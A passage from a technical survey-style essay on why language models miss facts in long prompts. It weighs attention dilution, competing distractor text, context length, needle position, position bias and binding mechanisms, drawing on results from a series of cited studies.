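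The factor of 1.5 comes from making scores grow with the logarithm of the prompt length, since ln(32,000)/ln(1,000) is about 1.5. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model to show why this rate works. In that model, the tokens' vectors all become alike if scores grow more slowly, and each token attends only to itself if they grow faster. Some Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, use this kind of scaling.

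Another option is to replace softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that one such function, entmax, can keep the weight on a fixed number of relevant tokens constant at any length, provided their scores are far enough above the rest. Neutral filler then causes no dilution, so adding it should not make a model with this kind of attention miss the needle more often.

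#### Natural misses should come from prompts with small margins

Dilution can also produce large amplification factors. Bansal and colleagues count a retrieval as successful if the needle's attention mass reaches a threshold. If the threshold is one half, the model misses whenever the margin is below ln(N). Suppose margins are normally distributed across prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 misses with 1,000 filler tokens. The table shows the resulting miss rates for two distributions with this natural miss rate.

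| Filler tokens | Mean margin 10.6, standard deviation 1 | Mean margin 14.3, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 8,000 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 32,000 | 40% | 2.3% |

At 8,000 tokens, the amplification factor is about 500 in the first case and 37 in the second. The same mechanism can therefore amplify rare misses a lot or a little, depending on how much the margins vary, so the size of the factor is weak evidence about the cause.

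More usefully, dilution predicts which prompts fail. The prompts that miss with 1,000 filler tokens should be those with the smallest margins, and if added filler leaves the margins unchanged, they should all still miss with 8,000. A natural miss would be evidence against dilution if it disappeared when a researcher added neutral filler, or if the retrieval heads put nearly all their weight on the needle.

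#### Moving the needle should change nothing by itself

The softmax denominator is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If moving the needle leaves every token's score unchanged, the needle receives the same attention mass from a question at the end of the prompt whether it sits at 10%, 50% or 90% depth. With fixed scores, dilution in a single head therefore can't produce a U-shaped curve or any other effect of position.

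In a real model, the scores don't stay fixed. RoPE makes them depend on distance, and earlier layers may represent the needle differently depending on what comes before it. Either effect can change the margin, and dilution then determines how much that change affects the needle's attention weight. If moving the needle to the middle lowers its score by 1, its weight falls from 0.75 to 0.52 with 1,000 filler tokens, and from 0.09 to 0.03 with 32,000. A head that needs half its weight on the needle would succeed at both positions in the shorter prompt and fail at both in the longer one.

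## Is it the length of the context or the competing text that causes misses?

A length sweep usually can't answer this question, because the added text also competes with the needle. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues lengthened prompts with the passages a search system ranked as most relevant, so a 30-passage prompt had more competitors as well as more tokens than a 10-passage prompt. Later studies separate the two by adding filler that barely competes, or by keeping the length fixed and changing the text. Their results suggest that competing text causes most of the misses when a model has to look up a single fact. Length itself seems to hurt performance on reasoning tasks, and in some models when the context is very long.

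### Losses with almost nothing competing

The main evidence against length itself comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the information needed to solve them and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They used four tasks:

- **VarSum** gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three of them.
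- **GSM8K** consists of school-level math word problems.
- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice exam questions.
- **HumanEval** asks for a short program that fits a description.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to recite each problem word for word and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63% to 39%. Mistral 7B's HumanEval score fell from 35% to zero, while its recitation improved. Retrieval was not always perfect, despite the paper's title, as Llama's recitation fell from 100% to 83% on VarSum and Mistral's from 97% to 69% on MMLU.

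The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces. They also tried putting the spaces before the problem, so that the information stayed next to the question. In a third test, they masked the filler, so later tokens could not attend to it but kept the same position numbers. Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so dilution can't explain a loss in this condition. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

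| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Spaces in between | Spaces before the problem | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | about 96% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| GSM8K | about 87% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| MMLU | about 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

The loss on MMLU was about the same whatever the filler, but on VarSum essays caused a much larger loss than spaces, so the content of the filler mattered there too. Moving the spaces in front of the problem cut the VarSum loss from 48 points to 20, which suggests that much of the loss with spaces came from the distance between the values and the question.

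Larger commercial models were mostly more robust when the filler was spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every VarSum problem right at 30,000 tokens. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

These are mostly reasoning tasks, so many of the errors are probably not retrieval misses. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2. But the recitation test shows only that a model can find the information when told to recite it, not that it found the information while solving the problem. A VarSum answer is wrong if the model looks up even one of the three values incorrectly.

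Du and colleagues also had Mistral recite the relevant text and then solve the problem from the recitation in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised its GSM8K score from 36% to 67%. The shorter prompt may have made the reasoning easier, or reciting the text first may have prevented retrieval errors.

### A test with visible neutral filler

Liu (2026, a different Liu from those of the earlier studies) challenged the masking result with a pure retrieval task in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ended by asking for the code. The study tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, SmolLM2, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2.

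For each trial, Liu built four prompts with the same needle and question:

- The short prompt had no filler.
- The neutral prompt had random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- The competing prompt had statements in the same form as the needle, with subjects drawn at random from 51 nouns.
- The masked prompt had neutral filler that the model could not attend to, with positions preserved.

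The three longer prompts had the same length and needle position. The study covered 126,473 trials. It measured *loss* as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct code's probability in the short prompt to its probability in the longer one. A loss of 0.7 means the probability halved, and 2.3 means it fell to a tenth.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, except that the accuracy range for competing statements covers lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The losses for neutral and masked filler are for random numbers, and the accuracies cover all three kinds of neutral filler.

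| Filler | Median loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 96–99% |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 48–54% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 11–21% |

Neutral filler barely reduced this model's accuracy. Three of the other models also did well with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens, the longest length tested on all of them. OLMo 2 was the exception, with 91% accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

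Masking the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving them visible did not lower it at all. Liu concludes that masking harms the model by creating long gaps in position that never occur in training, so this drop doesn't measure the harm from length. The effect varies by model, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B the loss from masking was only 0.1 to 0.4.

Liu also repeated the masking experiment on MMLU, and two models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the original result holds up. In a smaller MMLU test of several fillers at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with spaces. Thousands of consecutive spaces are evidently not a neutral filler for this model, perhaps because such prompts are so unusual.

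The essay results are harder to dismiss because essays are visible, ordinary prose unrelated to the questions, and adding 7,500 tokens of them lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 21 points. Liu's test of visible text on MMLU stopped at 4,096 tokens and used a different model. Length may therefore still harm reasoning, as Liu acknowledges. The two studies largely agree on retrieval, since the models in the earlier one could usually still recite the problem.

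### Many of the competing statements were contradictions

The competing statements used only 51 nouns, so some of them gave a second code for the river. The average number of these rival statements rose from 0.8 in prompts of 512 tokens to 50.5 in prompts of 32,768. Among competing prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a rival and 25% to 52% with at least one, depending on the model.

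But the question didn't say which code was right. If a prompt gives two codes for the river, a model that finds both and gives each a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. The table compares the mean losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens with the losses from an even split.

| Rivals in the prompt | Measured loss | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
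| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | at least 1.95 |

The higher measured losses don't mean that the model had trouble finding the needle. A model that found both codes, put 93% of its probability on one of them and was right half the time would also have an average loss of 1.37. In longer prompts, the model was right 11% to 21% of the time, which is better than chance. Picking a code at random would be right about 8% of the time at 8,000 tokens, where there were about 13 rivals, and about 2% at 32,000, where there were about 50.

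The same problem affects a test by Ghaffari and colleagues. Gemma 3 4B made no errors with up to 400 sentences of generic filler. The researchers then used 50 surrounding sentences and replaced some with decoys that differed from the needle only in the number they contained. Accuracy was 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five. Picking at random among the needle and decoys would give 50%, 33% and 17%, and with only 15 trials per condition, the results are consistent with that.

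If the prompt supports more than one answer to a question, a wrong answer is not clearly a retrieval miss. A question that tests retrieval among competing passages has to identify the right one, for example by asking for the deposit in the signed lease when the prompt also contains an earlier draft.

Competitors that give codes for other nouns do not create this ambiguity. In Liu's study, they did little harm in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Their effect in longer prompts is unknown because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival.

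A second test by Ghaffari and colleagues partly fills this gap. They gave models 300 records totaling about 20,000 tokens and asked questions such as which castle belongs to a certain fictional character. When the other 299 records were about unrelated objects, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors. When those records used the same sentence as the needle but named other characters, Claude got 4 of 36 questions wrong and GPT-4.1 got 2 of 60 wrong. Competing records can therefore cause misses even when they don't contradict the needle, though the counts are small. About a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, and those calls may have included harder prompts.

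In both of its errors, GPT-4.1 cited the right record but gave the wrong answer. This looks more like a failure to copy the fact than a failure to find it.

### Attention mass as a predictor of loss

Liu also measured attention on every trial. For each setup, Liu picked the eight heads that put the most attention on the needle in the short prompt, then averaged their attention mass on the needle at the last token of the question. Across models, this average ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 in short prompts and from 0.17 to 0.31 in prompts with competing statements.

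For prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of attention mass explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained only 2% to 8%. At these lengths, when attention mass halved in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct code's probability typically fell to about a fifth. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention mass explained about a third of the variation in two models, and length explained 2% to 3%.

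Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no loss until its attention mass on the needle fell to about 0.35, and the loss then rose steeply. A threshold like this could explain why neutral filler does no harm, since attention can be diluted considerably before the answer changes. The dilution formula gives a 13-token needle among 32,000 tokens of neutral filler a mass of 0.35 if its margin is about 7.2. That margin is within the range of 7 to 10 that Gao and colleagues measured for easy filler in a different model.

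But most of the evidence linking attention to loss comes from prompts with rivals. A model that finds two codes for the river will attend to both, so its attention on the needle and its probability for the correct code will fall together even if its retrieval works perfectly. In prompts without rivals, attention mass explained only 2% to 10% of the variation in loss. This is weak evidence either way, because losses in those prompts were so small that there was little variation to explain. Ordinary prompts that state a fact once and don't contradict it are most like the prompts without rivals.

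Liu notes that the evidence is correlational because the study measured attention without changing it. All the retrieval results also come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

### Why the first competitors do the most harm

Gao and colleagues avoided contradictions by using real questions and Wikipedia passages. Their *hard distractors* were passages a search system ranked as relevant but that did not contain the answer. They kept the prompt length fixed and varied how much of the filler was hard distractors. The rest of the filler was a repeated passage about green grass and blue sky. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

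| Share of hard distractors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 85.5% |
| 3% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 62.0% |

The first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total drop, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm. In a prompt this long, though, the first 10% of distractors is about 100 passages.

The dilution formula predicts this shape. The softmax denominator grows linearly as hard distractors replace easy filler, so the needle's attention mass falls quickly at first and then levels off. On the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the margin over easy filler was on average 5.83 larger than the margin over hard distractors, so one hard token received as much weight as about 340 easy ones. When 10% of the filler was hard, it received about 97% of the weight that went to filler.

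The difference between the margins also shrank, from 8.0 when 1% of the filler was hard to 4.1 when 90% was hard, so the first hard distractors had an even greater advantage over the easy filler around them.

The formula correctly predicts that the first hard distractors cause most of the decline, but it overstates their share. With an answer passage of 125 tokens and margins of 8 and 2.2, the first 10% of hard distractors would account for about 91% of the fall in attention mass, compared with 58% of the fall in accuracy, so accuracy isn't proportional to attention mass.

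This shape also complicates experiments that replace only some of the competitors. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They then replaced 15 of the 19 most relevant distractors with less relevant passages of the same length. The share of exactly correct answers from one model, Phi-2, rose from 24.5% to 30.5%. It was 52.5% with the answer passage alone, so replacing the distractors recovered only 6 of the 28 points lost. Length may account for some of the remaining loss, but the four strong competitors still in the prompt may have caused most of it.

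### Neutral filler is not always harmless

Gao and colleagues report results for prompts without hard distractors, which show how much other filler lowers accuracy at greater lengths. The table gives accuracy at 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. Each figure is based on 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Model and questions | Repeated passage | Random Wikipedia passages | Hard distractors only |
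|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 89% → 87% | 89% → 83% | 83% → 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 87% → 70% | 80% → 49% | 67% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 85% → 68% | 79% → 45% | 74% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Natural Questions | 76% → 56% | 75% → 31% | 58% → 23% |

For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the repeated passage did almost no harm. On HotpotQA, the same filler more than doubled the error rate, which fits the larger losses Du and colleagues found on reasoning tasks. The other two models lost many points on Natural Questions even with the repeated passage. The claim that length does little harm therefore doesn't hold for every model at 128,000 tokens.

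In every row, random Wikipedia passages did more harm than the repeated passage. They are off topic, but they look like the answer passage, so they may compete with it more. Liu's neutral filler was very different from the needle, and a sentence about a secret code is easy to spot among random numbers.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They began with a prompt of about 128,000 tokens in which 20% of the filler was hard distractors and 80% was random passages, then shortened it by removing only random passages. Accuracy rose about as much as when they began with the opposite mix and removed only hard distractors. The two results differed only below 47,000 tokens, when few hard distractors were left in the second prompt.

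If the random passages competed with the needle for attention as little as the repeated passage did, removing all of them should have raised the needle's attention mass by less than 2%. Either the random passages took more attention than the repeated one, or the length of the prompt hurt retrieval in some other way.

The researchers also shortened prompts while keeping the share of hard distractors fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy improved in all three cases. They attribute the improvement to the shorter length. But the number of hard distractors also fell, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of having fewer hard distractors.

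### Newer models lose less

Length and competition both have smaller effects in recent commercial models. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents, then added two or four other documents, either on the same topic or chosen at random. Adding four documents roughly tripled the amount of text. The table shows accuracy with and without the added documents.

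| Model | Source alone | Four random documents | Four related documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Related documents caused more errors than random ones in GPT-5 mini, and the difference was statistically significant in the combined results for two and four documents. It was small or inconsistent in the other models. About half the questions required reasoning, and the models got about a quarter wrong with no added text, so most of these errors probably have little to do with retrieval from a long prompt.

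In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the effect of removing filler. The questions were about short facts hidden in text from old books, and many required combining several facts. Cutting the prompt to a quarter of its length while keeping all the facts raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 improved by less than 2 points, which could be chance. In these prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, neutral filler measurably hurt only the weaker models.

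### What does a length sweep amplify?

If the filler is neutral and the question asks for a single fact, lengthening the context may cause few extra misses. Llama 3.1 8B's miss rate on Natural Questions rose from 11% to 13% when the repeated passage filled 32 times as many tokens, an amplification factor of 1.2. The model processed about 36,000 tokens per miss at the shorter length and nearly a million at the longer one. When the question requires reasoning, neutral filler causes more errors, but in many of them the model finds the fact and fails to use it.

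If the filler competes with the needle, lengthening the context also adds competitors. This mainly increases failures to choose the right passage from several similar ones, which a researcher can produce without a long prompt. With only hard distractors as filler, Llama 3.1 8B missed 17.5% of Natural Questions at 4,000 tokens and 38% at 128,000 tokens. That is one miss per 23,000 tokens read at the shorter length, and one per roughly 340,000 at the longer.

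Misses caused by competing text resemble natural misses only if ordinary prompts contain similar competing text. A folder of leases for different apartments does, because it states many deposits in nearly the same words. A single short lease that states its deposit once may have no closely competing text, and a sweep with competing filler would then mostly collect misses that rarely happen on such a prompt.

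## Why does the position of the needle matter at a fixed length?

Dilution in a single head can't explain why a model finds a fact at the start of a prompt but misses it in the middle, because reordering the text leaves the softmax denominator unchanged. Researchers have proposed four other explanations for the effect of position: how layers pass information along, the position terms in attention scores, where answers appeared in training, and how a model keeps track of which items belong together. The distinction matters for research on rare misses because only some of these would create the same weak spot in a short prompt.

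### How layers favor the start and the end

Information from one token can reach the last token directly or through the tokens in between. Early tokens have a greater number of indirect routes than later ones, because the causal mask lets every later token attend to them. The last token has a different advantage, which is that its own information survives without passing through attention, because *residual connections* add each layer's output to the vector that entered it.

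Both effects appear even in a prompt of four tokens. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each token contributes to the final vector at the last position. In the bottom row, each layer outputs the average of its attention output and the vector that entered it.

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
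| Two attention layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the trend in the middle row continues, with the first token's share approaching 100% as layers are added. The theorem assumes bounded weight matrices and leaves out residual connections, and this does not happen in real models.

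Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated the profile for a network with random weights. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is close to uniform, as in the table. Chowdhury ignored the parts of a layer that work on one token at a time. In a network of H layers without residual connections, a token a fraction x of the way through a long prompt then has influence in proportion to

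(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, a token's influence on the model's output is the same at every position. With more layers, that influence rises steeply toward the start of the context. Residual connections add a spike at the last token and increase the influence of tokens in the middle.

To test the formula, Chowdhury took an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and measured how much a slight change to the input at each of 2,048 positions changed the final vector at the last position. The formula's ranking of the positions almost exactly matched the measured one. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. The U-shape remained after training, and the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

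The paper overstates the problem when it describes the middle as a dead zone of order 1/(H − 1)!, which is about 4 × 10⁻²³ for 24 layers. That factor applies in full only to information that passes through attention in every layer, and residual connections let information skip attention in most layers. A hundredfold contrast is large, but far smaller than 22 orders of magnitude.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They treat each layer as a mixture of attention and the residual connection, and measure the proportions in each layer. They prove that, if later tokens attend on the whole to later positions, the causal mask shifts influence toward the start with each layer. Stronger residual connections and position encodings that favor recent tokens shift it toward the end. The resulting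 profile is often U-shaped, though it doesn't have to be.

They compared predicted and measured profiles in 30 combinations of model and dataset, using ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and mostly 256-token prompts. Turning the predicted profile into the measured one would require moving influence by an average of 9% of the prompt's length, compared with 62% for a theory without residual connections. Chowdhury objects that the argument is partly circular, because proportions measured in trained models may reflect training as well as architecture. That objection doesn't apply to the untrained Qwen2 model, though this is only one small network.

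### Does low influence mean more misses?

Neither study tests this. Chowdhury says that the measured quantity is not a direct measure of retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval for future work.

There are good reasons to doubt that influence and misses are closely connected. Nearly all current language models have a causal mask and residual connections, yet some have nearly flat depth curves. In Liu's study of neutral filler, even a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, about the size of the one Chowdhury measured, reliably retrieved codes at random depths in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens. A thousandfold difference in influence evidently doesn't have to cause many misses.

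The likely reason is that these profiles describe what happens when nothing in the prompt stands out. Chowdhury's formula assumes equal attention scores, and Herasimchyk and colleagues average over a thousand texts. A retrieval head instead gives one token a much higher score because of its content. The architecture may still make middle positions harder to learn, since positions with a weak influence on the output also receive a weak training signal. Chowdhury trained a new Qwen2 model for 100 steps and found that the middle fell further behind the end.

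If architecture does cause misses, depth would be an excellent stress variable. The influence profile depends on relative position and appears even in 256-token prompts, so the middle of a short prompt would have the same weakness as the middle of a long one. Moving the needle to the middle would make an existing cause of natural misses more common without adding a new one.

### When position outweighs content

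Position can also enter the attention score directly, and a head can then give the wrong token the highest score. Liu and colleagues prove a result about this in Proposition 4 of their 2023 flip-flop study. Their transformer has one layer and one head, and its position encoding gives token i the number i/C, where C is a large constant. The inputs are two kinds of write and a no-op, which leaves the stored bit unchanged.

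When the token at position i attends to the token at position j, the score has four parts:

content match + a × j/C + b × i/C + β × ij/C²

Here a depends on the content of token i and b on the content of token j. The coefficient β comes from the weights that the head applies to position in its queries and keys. At the end of a string of length T, the last term is about βT²/C² for a token near the end, but only βT/C² for the first token. The other terms grow no faster than T, so in a long enough string the βT²/C² term determines which token scores higher.

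Two strings show what β must be:

1. The first token is a write and all the rest are no-ops. The head should attend to the first token, but if β is positive, the final no-op eventually scores higher. So β can't be positive.
2. The first token is a write, and a second write comes just before the end. The head should attend to the second one, but if β is negative, the first eventually scores higher. So β can't be negative.

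A head that works at every length must therefore have a β of exactly zero, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce that. A small error can go unnoticed at the lengths used in training. Suppose content gives the correct write a lead of 10 over the final no-op, and the βT² term reduces that lead by 2 at 500 tokens. If we ignore the two middle parts of the score, the term reduces the lead by 5.6 at 834 tokens and by the full 10 at about 1,120. Beyond that length, the head puts most of its weight on the wrong token.

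Liu and colleagues observed this kind of failure. They trained a model on strings of 500 tokens, half of them writes, and tested it on a string of 834 tokens made up of a write, 32 no-ops, a different write and 800 more no-ops. The head correctly attended to the most recent write at early positions, but its attention drifted at later ones. By the end it attended entirely to recent no-ops, which contain no information about the stored bit.

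In dilution, 800 no-ops with similar scores would together outweigh the write, and the head's weight would be spread across all of them. In the drift example, the weight instead moved to a particular region of the string. Sharpening the softmax would make drift worse, as it would when a competitor outscores the needle.

Length itself may not have caused the drift, because the model had also never seen a gap anywhere near 800. Half of the training tokens were writes, so even a run of 20 no-ops had about a one-in-a-million chance of starting at any given point. The proposition also doesn't apply to most current models, because they use RoPE, which has no term that grows with the product of two positions.

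RoPE can still lower the score of a distant needle. Wu and colleagues analyze the slowest-rotating parts of the query and key, which earlier work found language models rely on most. When the query and key point in nearly the same direction, the loss of score is roughly proportional to (distance × θ)², where θ is the rotation per token, typically about 1/10,000. The loss at 1,000 tokens is therefore a hundredth of the loss at 10,000. This effect would contribute little to a natural miss on a short prompt, and on its own it would lower the scores of needles at the start of the prompt more than those in the middle.

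### Subtracting the position bias

If position bias in attention causes misses, removing it should improve accuracy. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Found in the Middle* by estimating how much attention each position attracts regardless of its content, then subtracting that amount. They used Vicuna 7B and Tulu 2 7B, both based on Llama, and two sets of questions with 10 or 20 documents in the prompt.

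When the answer was in the middle, the correction raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points. It beat ordinary attention in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because the correction involved no retraining, the gain suggests that these models could often identify the right document but gave it too little attention when it was in the middle of the prompt.

This is better evidence about misses than an influence profile, because the measured outcome is accuracy. It doesn't show where the bias came from, since architecture, position encoding and training could all produce the same preference for the ends. Both models are several years old, and a correction can do little for a model whose depth curve is already flat.

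### Where the answers were in training

A model may retrieve a needle less reliably from the middle of the context because its training rarely required it to use information there. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this idea in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, with tasks borrowed from psychology.

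In *free recall*, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In *running span*, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven words, with the number chosen at random, so the last word was needed in every trial but the seventh from the end in only one in seven.

Models trained on free recall were nearly perfect at every position, though they tended to begin with the first word. Models trained on running span did best on the most recent words. When the researchers trained models on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models produced a U-shaped curve in free recall. Llama stayed almost perfect at every position, but began its answers at either the start or the end of the list.

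Another task was closer to retrieval from a prompt. The model saw a list of symbols, then a short excerpt from it, and had to fill in the symbols that came next. When the excerpts came from all over the list, accuracy was close to its maximum at every position. When these were mixed with excerpts from near the end, both GPT-2 models developed a marked dip in accuracy in the middle of the list, and Llama developed a much smaller one.

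These results are hard to explain by architecture alone. The same networks had a dip or no dip depending on what they were trained to retrieve. The dip also appeared in lists of 64 items, so it doesn't require a long prompt.

Architecture still seems to contribute to the advantage of the start. On free recall, a recurrent network, which also reads from left to right, favored the start of the list, but T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, did not. Salvatore and colleagues then disabled attention layers in which at least one head had a strong attention sink on the first token. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost the U-shape, but they also recalled fewer words from the entire list. Disabling a layer removes everything it does, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sink.

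Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with smaller networks. Each prompt contained eight labeled items, and the network had to give the label that matched a final item. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position in training, the networks favored early positions, and deeper networks favored them more strongly. A U-shape appeared only when the training answers were always first or last, and only in networks with a position encoding. These experiments don't cleanly test the architectural theories, because the model that Wu and colleagues analyze has no residual connections to favor the end.

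#### Training data that reduced the gap

Real training data may have a similar skew. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (An, Ma et al., 2024) points out that the next word in ordinary text usually depends on nearby words, and that the instructions governing a chatbot's replies usually come at the start. A model could learn from these patterns that the middle of its context seldom matters.

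To counteract this, they had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about passages of 128 tokens and placed each passage at random among unrelated ones, in prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They then trained Mistral 7B further on about 1.4 million of these examples, along with some shorter ones. On three retrieval tests with 32,000-token prompts, its average score rose from 47.3% to 85.9%, and the gap across positions fell from 56.2 to 13.9 points.

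The architecture was the same before and after, so it can't have determined the size of the gap. But for a study of misses, the ratio between positions is more relevant than the difference. The average share of lost points fell by a factor of 3.7, from 52.7% to 14.1%, and the gap fell by a factor of 4.0. Misses became much rarer, but relative to their number, they were about as unevenly distributed across positions as before.

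So depth could still work as a stress variable in a model whose depth curve looks flat. If a newer model misses one needle in 10,000 near the ends and one in 500 in the middle, its accuracy is 99.99% and 99.8%. A sweep with 15 prompts per depth would probably show 100% at both, even though moving the needle from the ends to the middle raises the miss rate twentyfold. If the training account is right, researchers would also have to find the worst depth for each model separately, because developers train on different data.

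### Three ways to find the right item

A prompt often contains many items of the same kind, such as a list of tenants and their deposits. To answer a question about one tenant, the model has to track which deposit belongs to whom. Researchers call this *binding*. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) finds that models do this in three ways, one of which is more reliable at some positions than at others.

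The *positional* route identifies the clause the question is about by its position, for example the fourth, and takes the answer from there. The *lexical* route finds the clause that contains the word in the question. The *reflexive* route follows a pointer to the answer itself, which is useful when the answer comes before the word in the question. In "Tim loves tea," the causal mask prevents the vector for "Tim" from containing anything about tea. So to answer "Who loves tea?", the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follow it back.

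#### Making the routes give different answers

Normally all three routes lead to the same answer, so the researchers used pairs of prompts that separate them. A pair might look like this:

> Mia owns a kite, Raj owns a drum, Eva owns a lamp, and Leo owns a boat. What does Leo own?

> Raj owns a kite, Mia owns a lamp, Eva owns a drum, and Leo owns a boat. What does Mia own?

They ran the model on both prompts. They then copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and let the first run finish. The new answer depends on which kind of information in the copied vector the model uses.

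| Route | What the copied vector refers to | Answer from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | drum |
| Lexical | The clause with Mia | kite |
| Reflexive | The word "lamp" | lamp |

The last row could also mean that the copied vector already contained the finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the first prompt. The model did not give that word, but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval had begun. The vector from the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer, which had no target in the first prompt.

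#### Position becomes blurred in the middle

With 20 clauses in the prompt, the positional route determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last clause. When it pointed to a middle clause, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby clauses, which suggests that the positional route located middle clauses only roughly. The lexical and reflexive routes were more precise for these clauses. The pattern was similar in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

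The number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt. In lists of 3 to 20 clauses, the positional route became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. The researchers then padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as the list of 20. Each padded list behaved much as it had without padding, whereas all of them should have behaved like the longest list if length had been responsible.

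Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B with up to 500 tokens of filler between clauses, for a total of about 10,000. The lexical route weakened, so the model relied slightly more on position. But the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The researchers suggest that this combination could explain the lost-in-the-middle effect.

However, the researchers measured which route the model followed after an intervention, not how often it gave wrong answers without one. In an ordinary prompt, the routes point to the same item. When the researchers made the positional route point to the same item as one of the others, the model consistently gave that item. A blurred positional signal should therefore cause a miss only if the other routes are also weak.

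The account predicts that if the model falls back on imprecise information about position, its wrong answers should tend to be values from neighboring items. In a list of 20 tenants, it would give the deposit of a tenant one or two lines away more often than that of a tenant at the other end of the list. A researcher could check this in any collection of misses, without access to the model's internal vectors.

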